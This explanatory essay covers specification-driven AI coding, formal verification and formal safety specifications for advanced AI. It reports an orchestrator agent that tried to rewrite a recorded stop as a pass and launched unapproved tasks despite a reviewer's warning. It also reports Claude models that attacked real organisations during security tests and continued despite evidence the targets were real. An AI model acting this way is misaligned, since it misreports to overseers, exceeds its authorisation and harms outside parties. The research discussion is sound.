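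Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of writing a specification may come mainly from thinking about the goal before handing over the work. They propose testing this by having developers do the same tasks under three conditions: with no specification, with one that the agent can read, and with one that they write but the agent never sees. If the last two worked equally well, the agent would have gained little from reading the specification.

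Specifications also take effort to read, and most of the interviewees who used other people's tools read them only in part or had another agent review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots had written 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures don't prove that nobody read them. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. The tests would then pass, and reading the specification may be the developer's only chance to catch the error.

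### Detail and decay

Toolmakers mostly want a specification to describe what the software should do and leave the technical design to other files, but an estimated 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail. The estimate may be somewhat off because it relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of a sample of 1,000 documents. Of the specifications with such detail, 75% named particular functions, files, data structures or similar elements.

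Developers added detail when they didn't trust the agent with a difficult task, or when it needed facts it couldn't infer, such as how an internal system reports errors. But programmers often rename or reorganise functions without changing what the software does, so a specification full of function names goes out of date sooner.

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code can come to differ from its specification. Suppose the shop's specification allows returns for 30 days. If the agent writes code that allows 60, that is *implementation drift*, a form of non-compliance. If the owner later decides on 60 days and someone changes only the code, that is *spec decay*. In both cases the specification contains 30 and the code 60, so a consistency check can find the difference, but only someone who knows what the owner wants can decide which number to change.

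It is hard to measure from the repositories how often specifications go out of date. The researchers found only one saved version of 81.5% of the specification files, but this doesn't necessarily mean developers neglected them. OpenSpec creates a new file for each change and later moves it to an archive, and the researchers' method lost a file's earlier history when it moved. The interviews suggest why specifications go out of date. People mostly wrote them for large new features and skipped them for small changes and urgent repairs, any of which could make an older specification wrong without anyone opening it.

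### Do better specifications go with fewer bugs?

Claudino and colleagues looked for a connection between the quality of specifications and the quality of software. They scored the documents in 114 repositories on ten qualities, mostly from an international standard for requirements, and compared the highest-scoring third with the lowest. These are the medians for the repositories they could analyse:

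| Measure | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines of code | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Security weaknesses per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Number of changes | 439 | 942 |
| Number of contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

The drop in bug fixes is the study's most striking result, but it is measured as a share of all changes, which a project can lower by adding more features. Roughly, 20.4% of 439 changes is about 90 fixes and 11.8% of 942 is about 111, so the projects with better specifications may not have needed fewer repairs. The number of bugs per 1,000 lines was nearly the same in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. The study also counted bugs using warnings from a program that scans code for likely mistakes, so a well-written function that does the wrong thing wouldn't count.

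Across all the repositories, the specification score correlated weakly with the share of bug fixes (−0.21). Claudino and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, only one of their nine correlations would be significant, the one between better specifications and less complex code.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the specifications caused the difference. Careful developers may write both good specifications and good code. A project with a dozen contributors has more people to find bugs and more need of clear documents than a project with three, so team size could also influence the quality of the specification. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but didn't adjust for the size, age or language of the projects.

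### Inside one workflow

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of nine of their own projects, including computer programs, books and the paper itself. They used Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which wrote a record of decisions, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks for each project and was supposed to get their approval at every stage. One copy of the model reviewed the documents, and others carried out the tasks with instructions to change only certain files. Another copy, the orchestrator, managed the process and had to stop if any other file changed.

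In 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications, the first review reported at least one problem serious enough to need fixing before work continued. Common complaints were unsupported technical claims and subjective success criteria. Nobody checked how many of these complaints were justified.

The agents that carried out the tasks mostly kept to their files. The orchestrator reported unexpected changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised the files with cloud storage, and only one from an agent doing a task. But the check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In another, the orchestrator recorded that it had stopped, then tried to change the record to a pass, edited the wrong line, and carried on.

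In one case the orchestrator did ask whether to keep or replace the figures in a book chapter. Abdo and Brom replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures and added four new tasks. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator started the work within two minutes, and Abdo and Brom later had it undone. The vague reply explains the orchestrator's first mistake. Ignoring the reviewer's warning was a separate failure that a clearer specification could not have prevented, although a clearer reply might have made the warning unnecessary.

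Nearly all the controls in this workflow were instructions the model could ignore. Abdo and Brom think ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, which is also how *Concordat* kept a customer-service agent from acting without consent. They haven't tested this proposal, and they didn't compare their workflow with the same work done without the controls. They also designed the workflow themselves and had Claude Code analyse records that Claude Code had written.

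### Comparisons with and without a specification

Controlled experiments are still rare. Abdo and Brom cite a small one by Qu and colleagues, who tested Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, on 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions of the prompt, one of which ended with a passage on what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt included this passage, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. This suggests that a short statement of limits can make a large difference, though it is little evidence about the effect of the long documents that Kiro or Spec Kit produce.

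*CodeSpec* (2026) tests an agent, also called CodeSpec, that works from specifications a computer can run. The paper compares it with four other agents using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on FeatureBench, a set of tasks that require adding features to existing software. Across 200 tasks, CodeSpec scored 49.9% on the benchmark's main measure, compared with 46.1% for the next-best agent and 41.1% for Claude Code. CodeSpec fully completed 28 tasks and Claude Code 23. The average cost per task was $0.16 for CodeSpec and $0.10 for Claude Code.

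These agents differ in many ways besides their specifications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a specification. The result also depends on the measure. On a set of 100 tasks, CodeSpec had a higher main score than a simpler program called Mini-SWE-Agent (55.0% against 49.6%), but it finished fewer tasks (17 against 24).

An outdated specification can also do harm. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which coding agents worked on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Over 320 runs, when their instructions contained no warning about the mismatch, the agents followed the old file in 90.1% of their choices.

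## Does formalising intent close the specification gap or move it?

A formula can go out of date just as an instruction file can. If the shop changes banks, a rule that used to get customers their refunds on time may stop doing so, even though nobody has changed the rule or the program. Sceptics point to such cases and to mistakes in translation, and conclude that formalising a request moves the specification gap without shrinking it.

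A framework that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997 helps test this argument. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their paper, defines the *environment* as the part of the real world that matters to a project and the *machine* as the computer system that will be built and connected to it. What people want is nearly always something in the environment, such as money in a customer's account. Zave writes that the environment is the only thing that matters when it comes to requirements.

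In this scheme, the requirement *R* is a condition on the environment. The specification *S* covers only what the machine does about events it can detect. The *domain assumptions* *K* are statements about the world that must be true for *S* to achieve its purpose. Together, *S* and *K* must logically imply *R*:

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. For the shop's refunds, it might look like this:

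```
R:  If a return arrives on day t, the customer has the money by day t + 5.
S:  If someone scans a return on day t, the program instructs the bank by day t + 1.
K1: If a return arrives on day t, someone scans it by day t + 1.
K2: If the program instructs the bank on day t, the customer has the money by day t + 3.
```

The requirement follows from the other three lines. Someone scans the parcel by day *t* + 1, the program instructs the bank by day *t* + 2, and the money arrives by day *t* + 5.

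Now suppose Anna Novak's lamp arrives on Monday with a torn label, and a worker puts it on a shelf without scanning it. The program does nothing, so Novak never gets her money. The program has still met *S*, which applies only to scanned returns. A proof that it meets *S* would still be valid, and so would the derivation of *R*. The failure comes from K1, which was false that Monday.

Assumptions can also make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. If *K* includes the assumption that every customer gets their money within five days, *R* follows no matter what the program does. Anyone approving such a proof should read its assumptions first.

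### What a proof leaves open

The scheme leaves room for error in the choice of *R*, in the truth of *K* and in the link between the symbols and what they stand for. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave examples of the first two at a conference on accidental nuclear war.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that splits a number *C* into factors. Its specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, runs it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The program gives this kind of useless answer for every number because the specification allows 1 as a factor. If the programmer adds a rule excluding 1, the next version could return −1 and −14.

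It may also be unclear whose intention counts. In another of Smith's examples, the public wants peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. The request then passes through the defence department, weapons designers, a computer company and engineers to a technician, who writes a program to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program might do exactly what the engineers asked for without making peace any more likely.

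Smith gives a real example of a false assumption. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Officials doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the problem, because the designers would have based both on the same assumptions, which left out the moon.

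Smith's general argument starts from the fact that designers can't put the whole world into a computer. They build a simplified model of the relevant part, then write the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the specification and the program agree. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof doesn't test the relation between the model and the world. Simulations don't test it either, since they run inside the model.

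This objection decisively refutes the claim that a proof guarantees a good result, but it is a weaker argument against formalising. The radar designers would have left the moon out of a prose specification too, and K1 is just as false if the owner never writes it down. In such cases, formalising hasn't moved the error. Smith himself calls these proofs very useful, because trying to write one forces people to be explicit about the model and often exposes mistakes.

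Prose does have one advantage, which is that it can leave common sense unstated. Smith notes that contracts and other documents for human readers rely on a background of common sense, which computers in 1985 lacked. A buyer who orders a refrigerator doesn't need to specify that it mustn't throw objects across the room when someone opens the door. Language models now have much of this knowledge and can apply it to a prose request. A program that enforces a formula can't, so a translator has to include in the formula whatever common sense the task needs.

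### Can axioms fix what their symbols refer to?

Even Zave and Jackson's scheme relies on prose to link symbols to things. A *designation*, as they call it, informally describes what a basic formal term means in the environment. For the shop, one designation might be "scan(*x*) means that a warehouse worker has passed the label of return *x* under the reader". Someone could define "scan" using simpler symbols, but those would need designations too.

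In work from around 1980, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that adding more axioms could never remove this dependence. Suppose the shop has two customers, Anna Novak, who is active, and Ben Ito, who is not. The records contain two sentences, "active(novak)" and "not active(ito)". Both of these interpretations make the sentences true:

| Symbol | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
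|---|---|---|
| novak | Anna Novak | Ben Ito |
| ito | Ben Ito | Anna Novak |
| active | applies to Anna Novak only | applies to Ben Ito only |

The trick works for any number of people and any set of axioms. Take an interpretation *I* that makes all the axioms true, and a rule π that swaps things around without merging any of them. Then define a new interpretation *J* for each name *c* and each predicate *P*:

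*J*(*c*) = π(*I*(*c*))

*J*(*P*) = {π(*x*) : *x* is in *I*(*P*)}

The thing *c* names under *J* is in *P* under *J* exactly when the thing *c* names under *I* is in *P* under *I*. If the same swap is applied to relations such as "placed", every sentence keeps its truth value. Adding an axiom can't rule out *J*, because the swap also reinterprets that axiom's symbols. So even an ontology that excluded every unintended arrangement of customers and orders would permit the swapped interpretation.

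The usual reply is that axioms aren't the only thing that connects symbols to the world. The record "novak" exists because Anna Novak typed in her details, and when the program sends a message to that record, her phone rings. These causal links and the way the shop's staff use the name tie the record to her and not to Ito. Putnam answered that a theory of causation is just more theory, and a swap can reinterpret the word "causes" too. In 1984 David Lewis objected that this misses the point of the proposal, which is that the causal links themselves fix the reference, whatever anyone's sentences about them mean.

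Lewis's objection seems right, and nobody at the shop needs to worry that "novak" actually refers to Ito. But Putnam's swap has a practical counterpart. Suppose someone imports the customer list from a spreadsheet and all the addresses slip down by one row. Every customer still has exactly one address, so a reasoner finds no contradiction, but the letters go to the wrong people. The shop discovers the mistake when somebody compares a record with the person it is supposed to describe, or when a customer complains.

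### Where the bugs were in verified software

Studies of verified programs provide some evidence of where errors remain. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent, which is notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

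| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | The server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check is always true, so it can't fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the Chapar bugs came from a false domain assumption. Chapar is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages in a way that allowed the network to lose or duplicate them. In the researchers' test, one user stored "NA" under one name and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the first message again, and a server restored "NA". A third user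 could now see the reply but not the request. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the assumptions about communication hold, but in this test they did not.

IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once, although the program had code to prevent repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They counted the omission from the specification as a bug, but the developers didn't, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

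The table shows no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is as important as the 16 bugs found elsewhere in them. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the verified parts seem to have been very reliable. The bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of those parts, and a testing kit aimed at the edges could detect 13 of the 16.

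A more recent case is similar. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran the program over 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs. Every Lean proof about a running program depends on that software working correctly. The agent also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

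One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so someone who wants smaller files needs another guarantee.

A formal specification can be wrong even when the program is right. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes an example in a library that implements ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The specification used the wrong constant for rounding, so in one case it gave 2,496 where the standard gives 1,665. It also left out a step in encryption. The program did both correctly. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because the build system, by default, accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while the documentation listed the code as verified. Symbolic Software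 is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, but the post prints the relevant lines of code, so readers can check these errors.

### When "this is a simulation" is false

The assumptions given to an AI agent can be wrong too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

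In Zave and Jackson's terms, the testers' requirement was to measure hacking skill without harming anyone outside the test, and they assumed that nothing the model could reach was real. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

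The false assumption was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blamed the set-up and argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence out of context were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A requirement was also missing, because none of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

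A formal version of "no internet access" would have been equally false, but people can test an explicit assumption. Before each run, a short program could try to contact a few outside addresses and cancel the run if any responded. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. A capable agent, unlike an ordinary program, can also discover that an assumption is false. An internal research model did so in one of the four incidents and stopped its attack, but in most reruns of that situation it kept going. Relying on the agent as the only check would therefore be unwise.

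### The case for moving the gap

Researchers who verify whole systems have a strong reply to the relocation argument. They agree that a mistake in a specification can make a proof worthless, but point out that a larger proof can remove the need to trust that specification.

Suppose a programmer writes the shop's refund program in the language C and wants to prove that it meets a requirement *T*. The proof needs *L*, a formal description of what C programs do, which is long and easy to get wrong. Engineers could also prove that the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the processor, makes programs behave as *L* describes, given a description *H* of the processor. The two proofs then combine:

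program, *L* ⊢ *T*

compiler, *H* ⊢ *L*

program, compiler, *H* ⊢ *T*

The last line no longer includes the description of C. If that description contains a mistake, either one of the first two proofs fails or the mistake makes no difference to *T*. People still have to check *T* and *H*, but not *L*, which is now an internal detail.

The bugs in verified software fit this argument reasonably well. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its shim layer. In the encryption library, the mistakes in the specification went unnoticed because nobody had run the proofs that connect it to the program. Proving the simpler requirement that decryption recovers the original message would probably have exposed them too.

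The method works best when the outer requirement is simpler than the inner ones. This is often true of encryption, where a sentence about recovering messages can replace pages of arithmetic. It is less clearly true of the shop, where the requirement "every customer gets back what they are owed" is short, but most of the difficulty is in defining "owed".

A formal gap is also easier to inspect than the one between a prompt and a model's reading of it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what its proofs take for granted, including the compiler, the descriptions of certain processor instructions, and the match between the Lean specification and the published standard. It also states that the proofs don't cover timing leaks. A reviewer can work through this list, but no comparable list exists for a language model's interpretation of a prompt.

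Software can also track these assumptions. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes tools that find the assumptions behind each proof, so that a team can prove them, review them or test them while the program runs. If an assumption turns out to be false, the team can find every proof that relied on it. When the shop changes banks, for example, such a tool could list every rule that depends on the three-day transfer.

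A team can also test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, either those parts were unnecessary or the specification is incomplete. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checking programs, and independent reviewers used concrete counterexamples to find faults that the agents' own tests had missed. Some of the faults were in published standards. The paper also warns that an author and a reviewer can make the same mistake, and that the method does nothing to limit this for specifications.

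### When there is nothing definite to formalise

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs against general properties. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he distinguishes between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks some researchers promise far too much.

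One proposal he criticises is to prove AI systems safe relative to a formal model of the world. Someone would still have to show that the model is accurate enough, so he objects that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also discusses a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence harmless to humans. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, so nobody could write the necessary assumptions, let alone check them. The shop is in a much better position, because its owner can walk into the warehouse and see whether workers scan returns.

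*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, which builds formally verified systems for clients, argues that most software can't be given a precise and coherent specification today, even at great expense. The exceptions include compilers, encryption libraries and the small cores of some operating systems. These have clear boundaries, fairly simple mathematics, and users who agree on what the software should do.

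The PDF format has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of working programs, but it isn't another exception. After several years of work, Galois's formal specification of the format neither matched what real reader programs do nor settled what they should do. Users tend to blame the reader program when a document won't open, so every reader program repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. Galois could classify some documents in a large collection as good and some as malicious, but most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

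Clients often don't know what they want in unusual cases. When asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they typically reply that they haven't thought about that situation. The argument that formalising intent moves the specification gap assumes that an intention already exists and might be lost when it is formalised. These clients have no intention yet, and the formal question prompts somebody to form one. This can be valuable, but it can also waste time, because many of the cases never come up or don't matter to anyone.

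### What review is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters to check the translation into a specification. Suppose an AI system given a prose request does what the person wanted 80% of the time. On the formal route, the translation is faithful 75% of the time, and the finished program meets its specification 98% of the time. If an unfaithful translation always leads to failure, the formal route succeeds only 73.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the prose request.

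Now add a review that finds and repairs a share *r* of the translation errors. The success rate becomes

(0.75 + 0.25*r*) × 0.98

With *r* = 0.60, this is 88.2%. The formal route overtakes unreviewed prose once the review repairs about 27% of the errors. But the result is sensitive to things that the simple version leaves out:

| Route | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | | 80.0% |
| Formal, no review | 0.75 × 0.98 | 73.5% |
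| Formal, review repairs 60% of errors | (0.75 + 0.15) × 0.98 | 88.2% |
| The same, but review also spoils 10% of faithful translations | (0.675 + 0.15) × 0.98 | 80.9% |
| Formal with the original review, domain assumptions true 90% of the time | 0.882 × 0.90 | 79.4% |
| Prose, review repairs 60% of failures | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 92.0% |

The fifth row assumes that the 80% for prose already includes failures from false assumptions.

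The last row matters most because it gives prose the same review. If people can find and repair 60% of the failures on either route, prose does better. A review of the prose results has to repair only 41% of the failures to match the formal route's 88.2%. The case for formalising therefore depends on errors in a specification being easier to find than errors in the finished work. The experiments so far, which used small models to write the specifications and untrained people to read the formulas, suggest that 75% and 60% may both be too high.

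### When moving the gap is a gain

Errors are easier to find in a specification than in the program if the specification is much shorter and someone who knows the intent can check it, perhaps through examples. A specification as long as the program does not have this advantage. The factoring specification fits on one line, and a single test with 14 reveals its fault.

Formalising intent is also more worthwhile when the result will be reused. Spending a day reviewing a rule isn't worthwhile for one task, but it is if the rule governs 10,000 refunds. The same is true of a library definition or an encryption standard that many programs share. However, a mistake that reviewers miss affects all of those refunds or programs, so they have to be more careful when more depends on the rule.

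The people involved must also roughly agree on what should happen, and the domain assumptions must be few enough to test or monitor. A rule that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid meets these conditions. It is short, everyone at the shop would accept it, and the bank statement provides an independent check on the records. A definition of "active customer" for a single mailing meets hardly any of the conditions, and the owner would probably catch more mistakes by reading the list of names.

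## Can a formal specification carry human values to an advanced AI?

Human values are much harder to formalise than a limit on refunds, because they are complicated, disputed and hard to measure. Some researchers still want a machine-checkable statement of what a very capable AI system must never do, because testers can miss dangerous behaviour that appears only after release.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which changes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The safety specification corresponds to Zave and Jackson's requirement, since it is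 about the world, and the world model contains the domain assumptions.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to take this into account in a simple case. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a plan provably stays safe for *n* steps in the model, it stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

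If ε is one in a million, the probability that 1,000 steps are all safe is at least 99.9%, but if ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound drops to 36.8%. An agent that acts once a minute takes 1,000 steps in under 17 hours.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to work for all of them. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting what the person will do, but if the range is wide enough, almost nothing can be proved safe. Nearly any medical advice would fail, for example, because someone could misuse it.

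### What the specification would have to contain

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in natural language. Level 3 is a handwritten formal rule with a limited scope. At level 4, the rule is written in logic, but a neural network decides what counts as a person, for example. Level 7 "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Nobody has come close to level 7, and their proposal doesn't depend on it, because a safety specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes.

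Even this is difficult once people are involved, as the paper's examples show. The specification for an AI that translates programs from C to Rust is that the new program must do the same as the old one and lack certain security flaws. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is ordinary English that somebody would still have to formalise.

Philosophers have tried to define harm for a long time, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes the verdict that the results are "a mess". The paper offers a formal definition of its own. Leaving out some details, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome *o* when an alternative would have led to *o*′, and

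*u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′) and *u*(*o*) < *d*

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is for that person, and *d* is a default, the level they could normally expect.

Suppose Anna Novak returns her lamp on day 31, the shop's policy allows 30 days, and an agent refuses the refund. She would have been better off with the money, so the first condition is met. Whether the second is met depends on the default, *d*. The agent has harmed her if *d* reflects the leniency the shop has always shown, but not if it reflects only what the policy promises. Although the definition is precise, someone still has to make a moral judgement to set *d*, which people hoped the definition would make unnecessary.

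Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways around this. A developer could learn the specification from people's choices, but different goals can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. The developer could instead use a stricter rule that is easier to state, such as one that gives the AI no incentive to influence the outside world, but this rules out much of what makes an AI useful. AI systems could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases in which two candidates differ, much as TiCoder does for small programs. Dalrymple and colleagues also make the fair point that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too.

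### The research programmes in 2026

The largest programme built on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

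Since then the programme has moved away from the gatekeeper. Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the project. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that work now goes to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

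A firewall is a sensible choice because engineers can specify fairly precisely what it should block. Success would be good evidence that AI makes verification easier, but little evidence about whether anyone can formalise human values. Ammann seems well aware of this. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit. Part of the programme therefore studies how to help people state what they want and how groups with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification. The programme is due to end in 2027, and these questions are still open.

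Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, is pursuing another version of it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. Its "Scientist AI" would predict what is likely to happen without having goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor first estimates the likely consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents the design's safety argument, which includes a mathematical bound and separately addresses which events count as harmful. An honest predictor would help a great deal with the world model. But it can estimate the probability of harm only after someone has said what counts as harm, so the problem of the default in Novak's case remains.

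### Specifications that don't mention people

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified systems, has proposed avoiding the problem by keeping humans out of the top-level specification. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he argues that end-to-end proofs reduce the number of specifications people must trust. He illustrates a top-level specification without humans with a small system, a door opener for a Lego garage, which has a proof that only the holder of a certain private key can open or close the door over the internet.

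The garage key is a number, which mathematicians know how to reason about, so nobody has to define ownership or consent. The same approach could limit which files an AI system may read, how much computing power it may use, or which machines it may contact. These limits meet the conditions under which formalising works well, and a sandbox proven to enforce them might have prevented some of the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests.

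The objection to a specification that doesn't mention people is that it leaves out what they care about. A garage door system can meet such a specification even if a thief opens the door with a stolen phone that holds the key, or the owner closes the door on a child. An advanced AI could do much of its harm through channels that any useful specification has to allow, such as conversation. For example, a chatbot could persuade someone to stop taking their medicine without accessing a forbidden file or using extra computing power. So these specifications can provide a good lower layer of protection, but they can't replace a decision about what the AI should do for people.

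### What a contract leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's formal goal to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all, can't describe some of them, and can't prove in court that others occurred.

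Contracts leave things out, but they mostly work because shared norms and courts fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because the worker knows what the employer would think of breaking it. A court would probably treat this as an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI also needs a way to fill gaps using the norms around it. Today's language models can do some of this when they read a prose request, but a verifier that checks only the formula about boxes would not flag the broken vase.

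Economists have also found that strong incentives for one part of a job can make the rest worse. If a school pays teachers only for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect whatever the tests don't measure, and a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same danger in a powerful AI whose goal covers only part of what people want.

### Optimising part of a goal

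In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned this worry into a theorem, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal mentions only some of them. The result depends on these assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person, if nothing else changes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the AI can't increase them all at once.
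- The AI keeps pushing the specified attributes up for as long as it can.

Under these assumptions, if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions under which the person's overall value can fall arbitrarily low. Roughly, the loss from reducing the omitted attributes must outgrow any possible gain in the others.

Suppose the shop's staff have 100 hours a week, and an agent divides them between sending out orders (*x* hours) and answering customers' questions (*y* hours). The owner cares about both, with diminishing returns:

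value = ln *x* + ln *y*, where *x* + *y* = 100

But the specification mentions only orders, so the agent keeps raising *x*:

| Hours on orders | Hours on questions | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

At first the agent makes the owner better off, because the shop was spending too little time on orders. An owner who judged it by its first few weeks would be very pleased. After the halfway point the agent does harm, and the value to the owner can fall without limit.

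This result depends on the theorem's assumptions. If every hour were equally valuable, so that the value was *x* + *y*, it would be 100 in every row and the omission would do no harm. If the shop could hire extra staff for orders, the two tasks would no longer compete. A law that guaranteed ten hours for questions would also stop the fall. All real specifications are incomplete, but the theorem therefore doesn't imply that they all lead to disaster.

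Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change anything the goal doesn't mention. In the example, that would hold questions at 90 hours and leave the agent nothing to improve. The other, which works better here, is to let the person revise the goal as the work goes on. If the agent moved 20 hours at a time, the owner would see things get worse when questions fell to 70 hours and could add questions to the goal.

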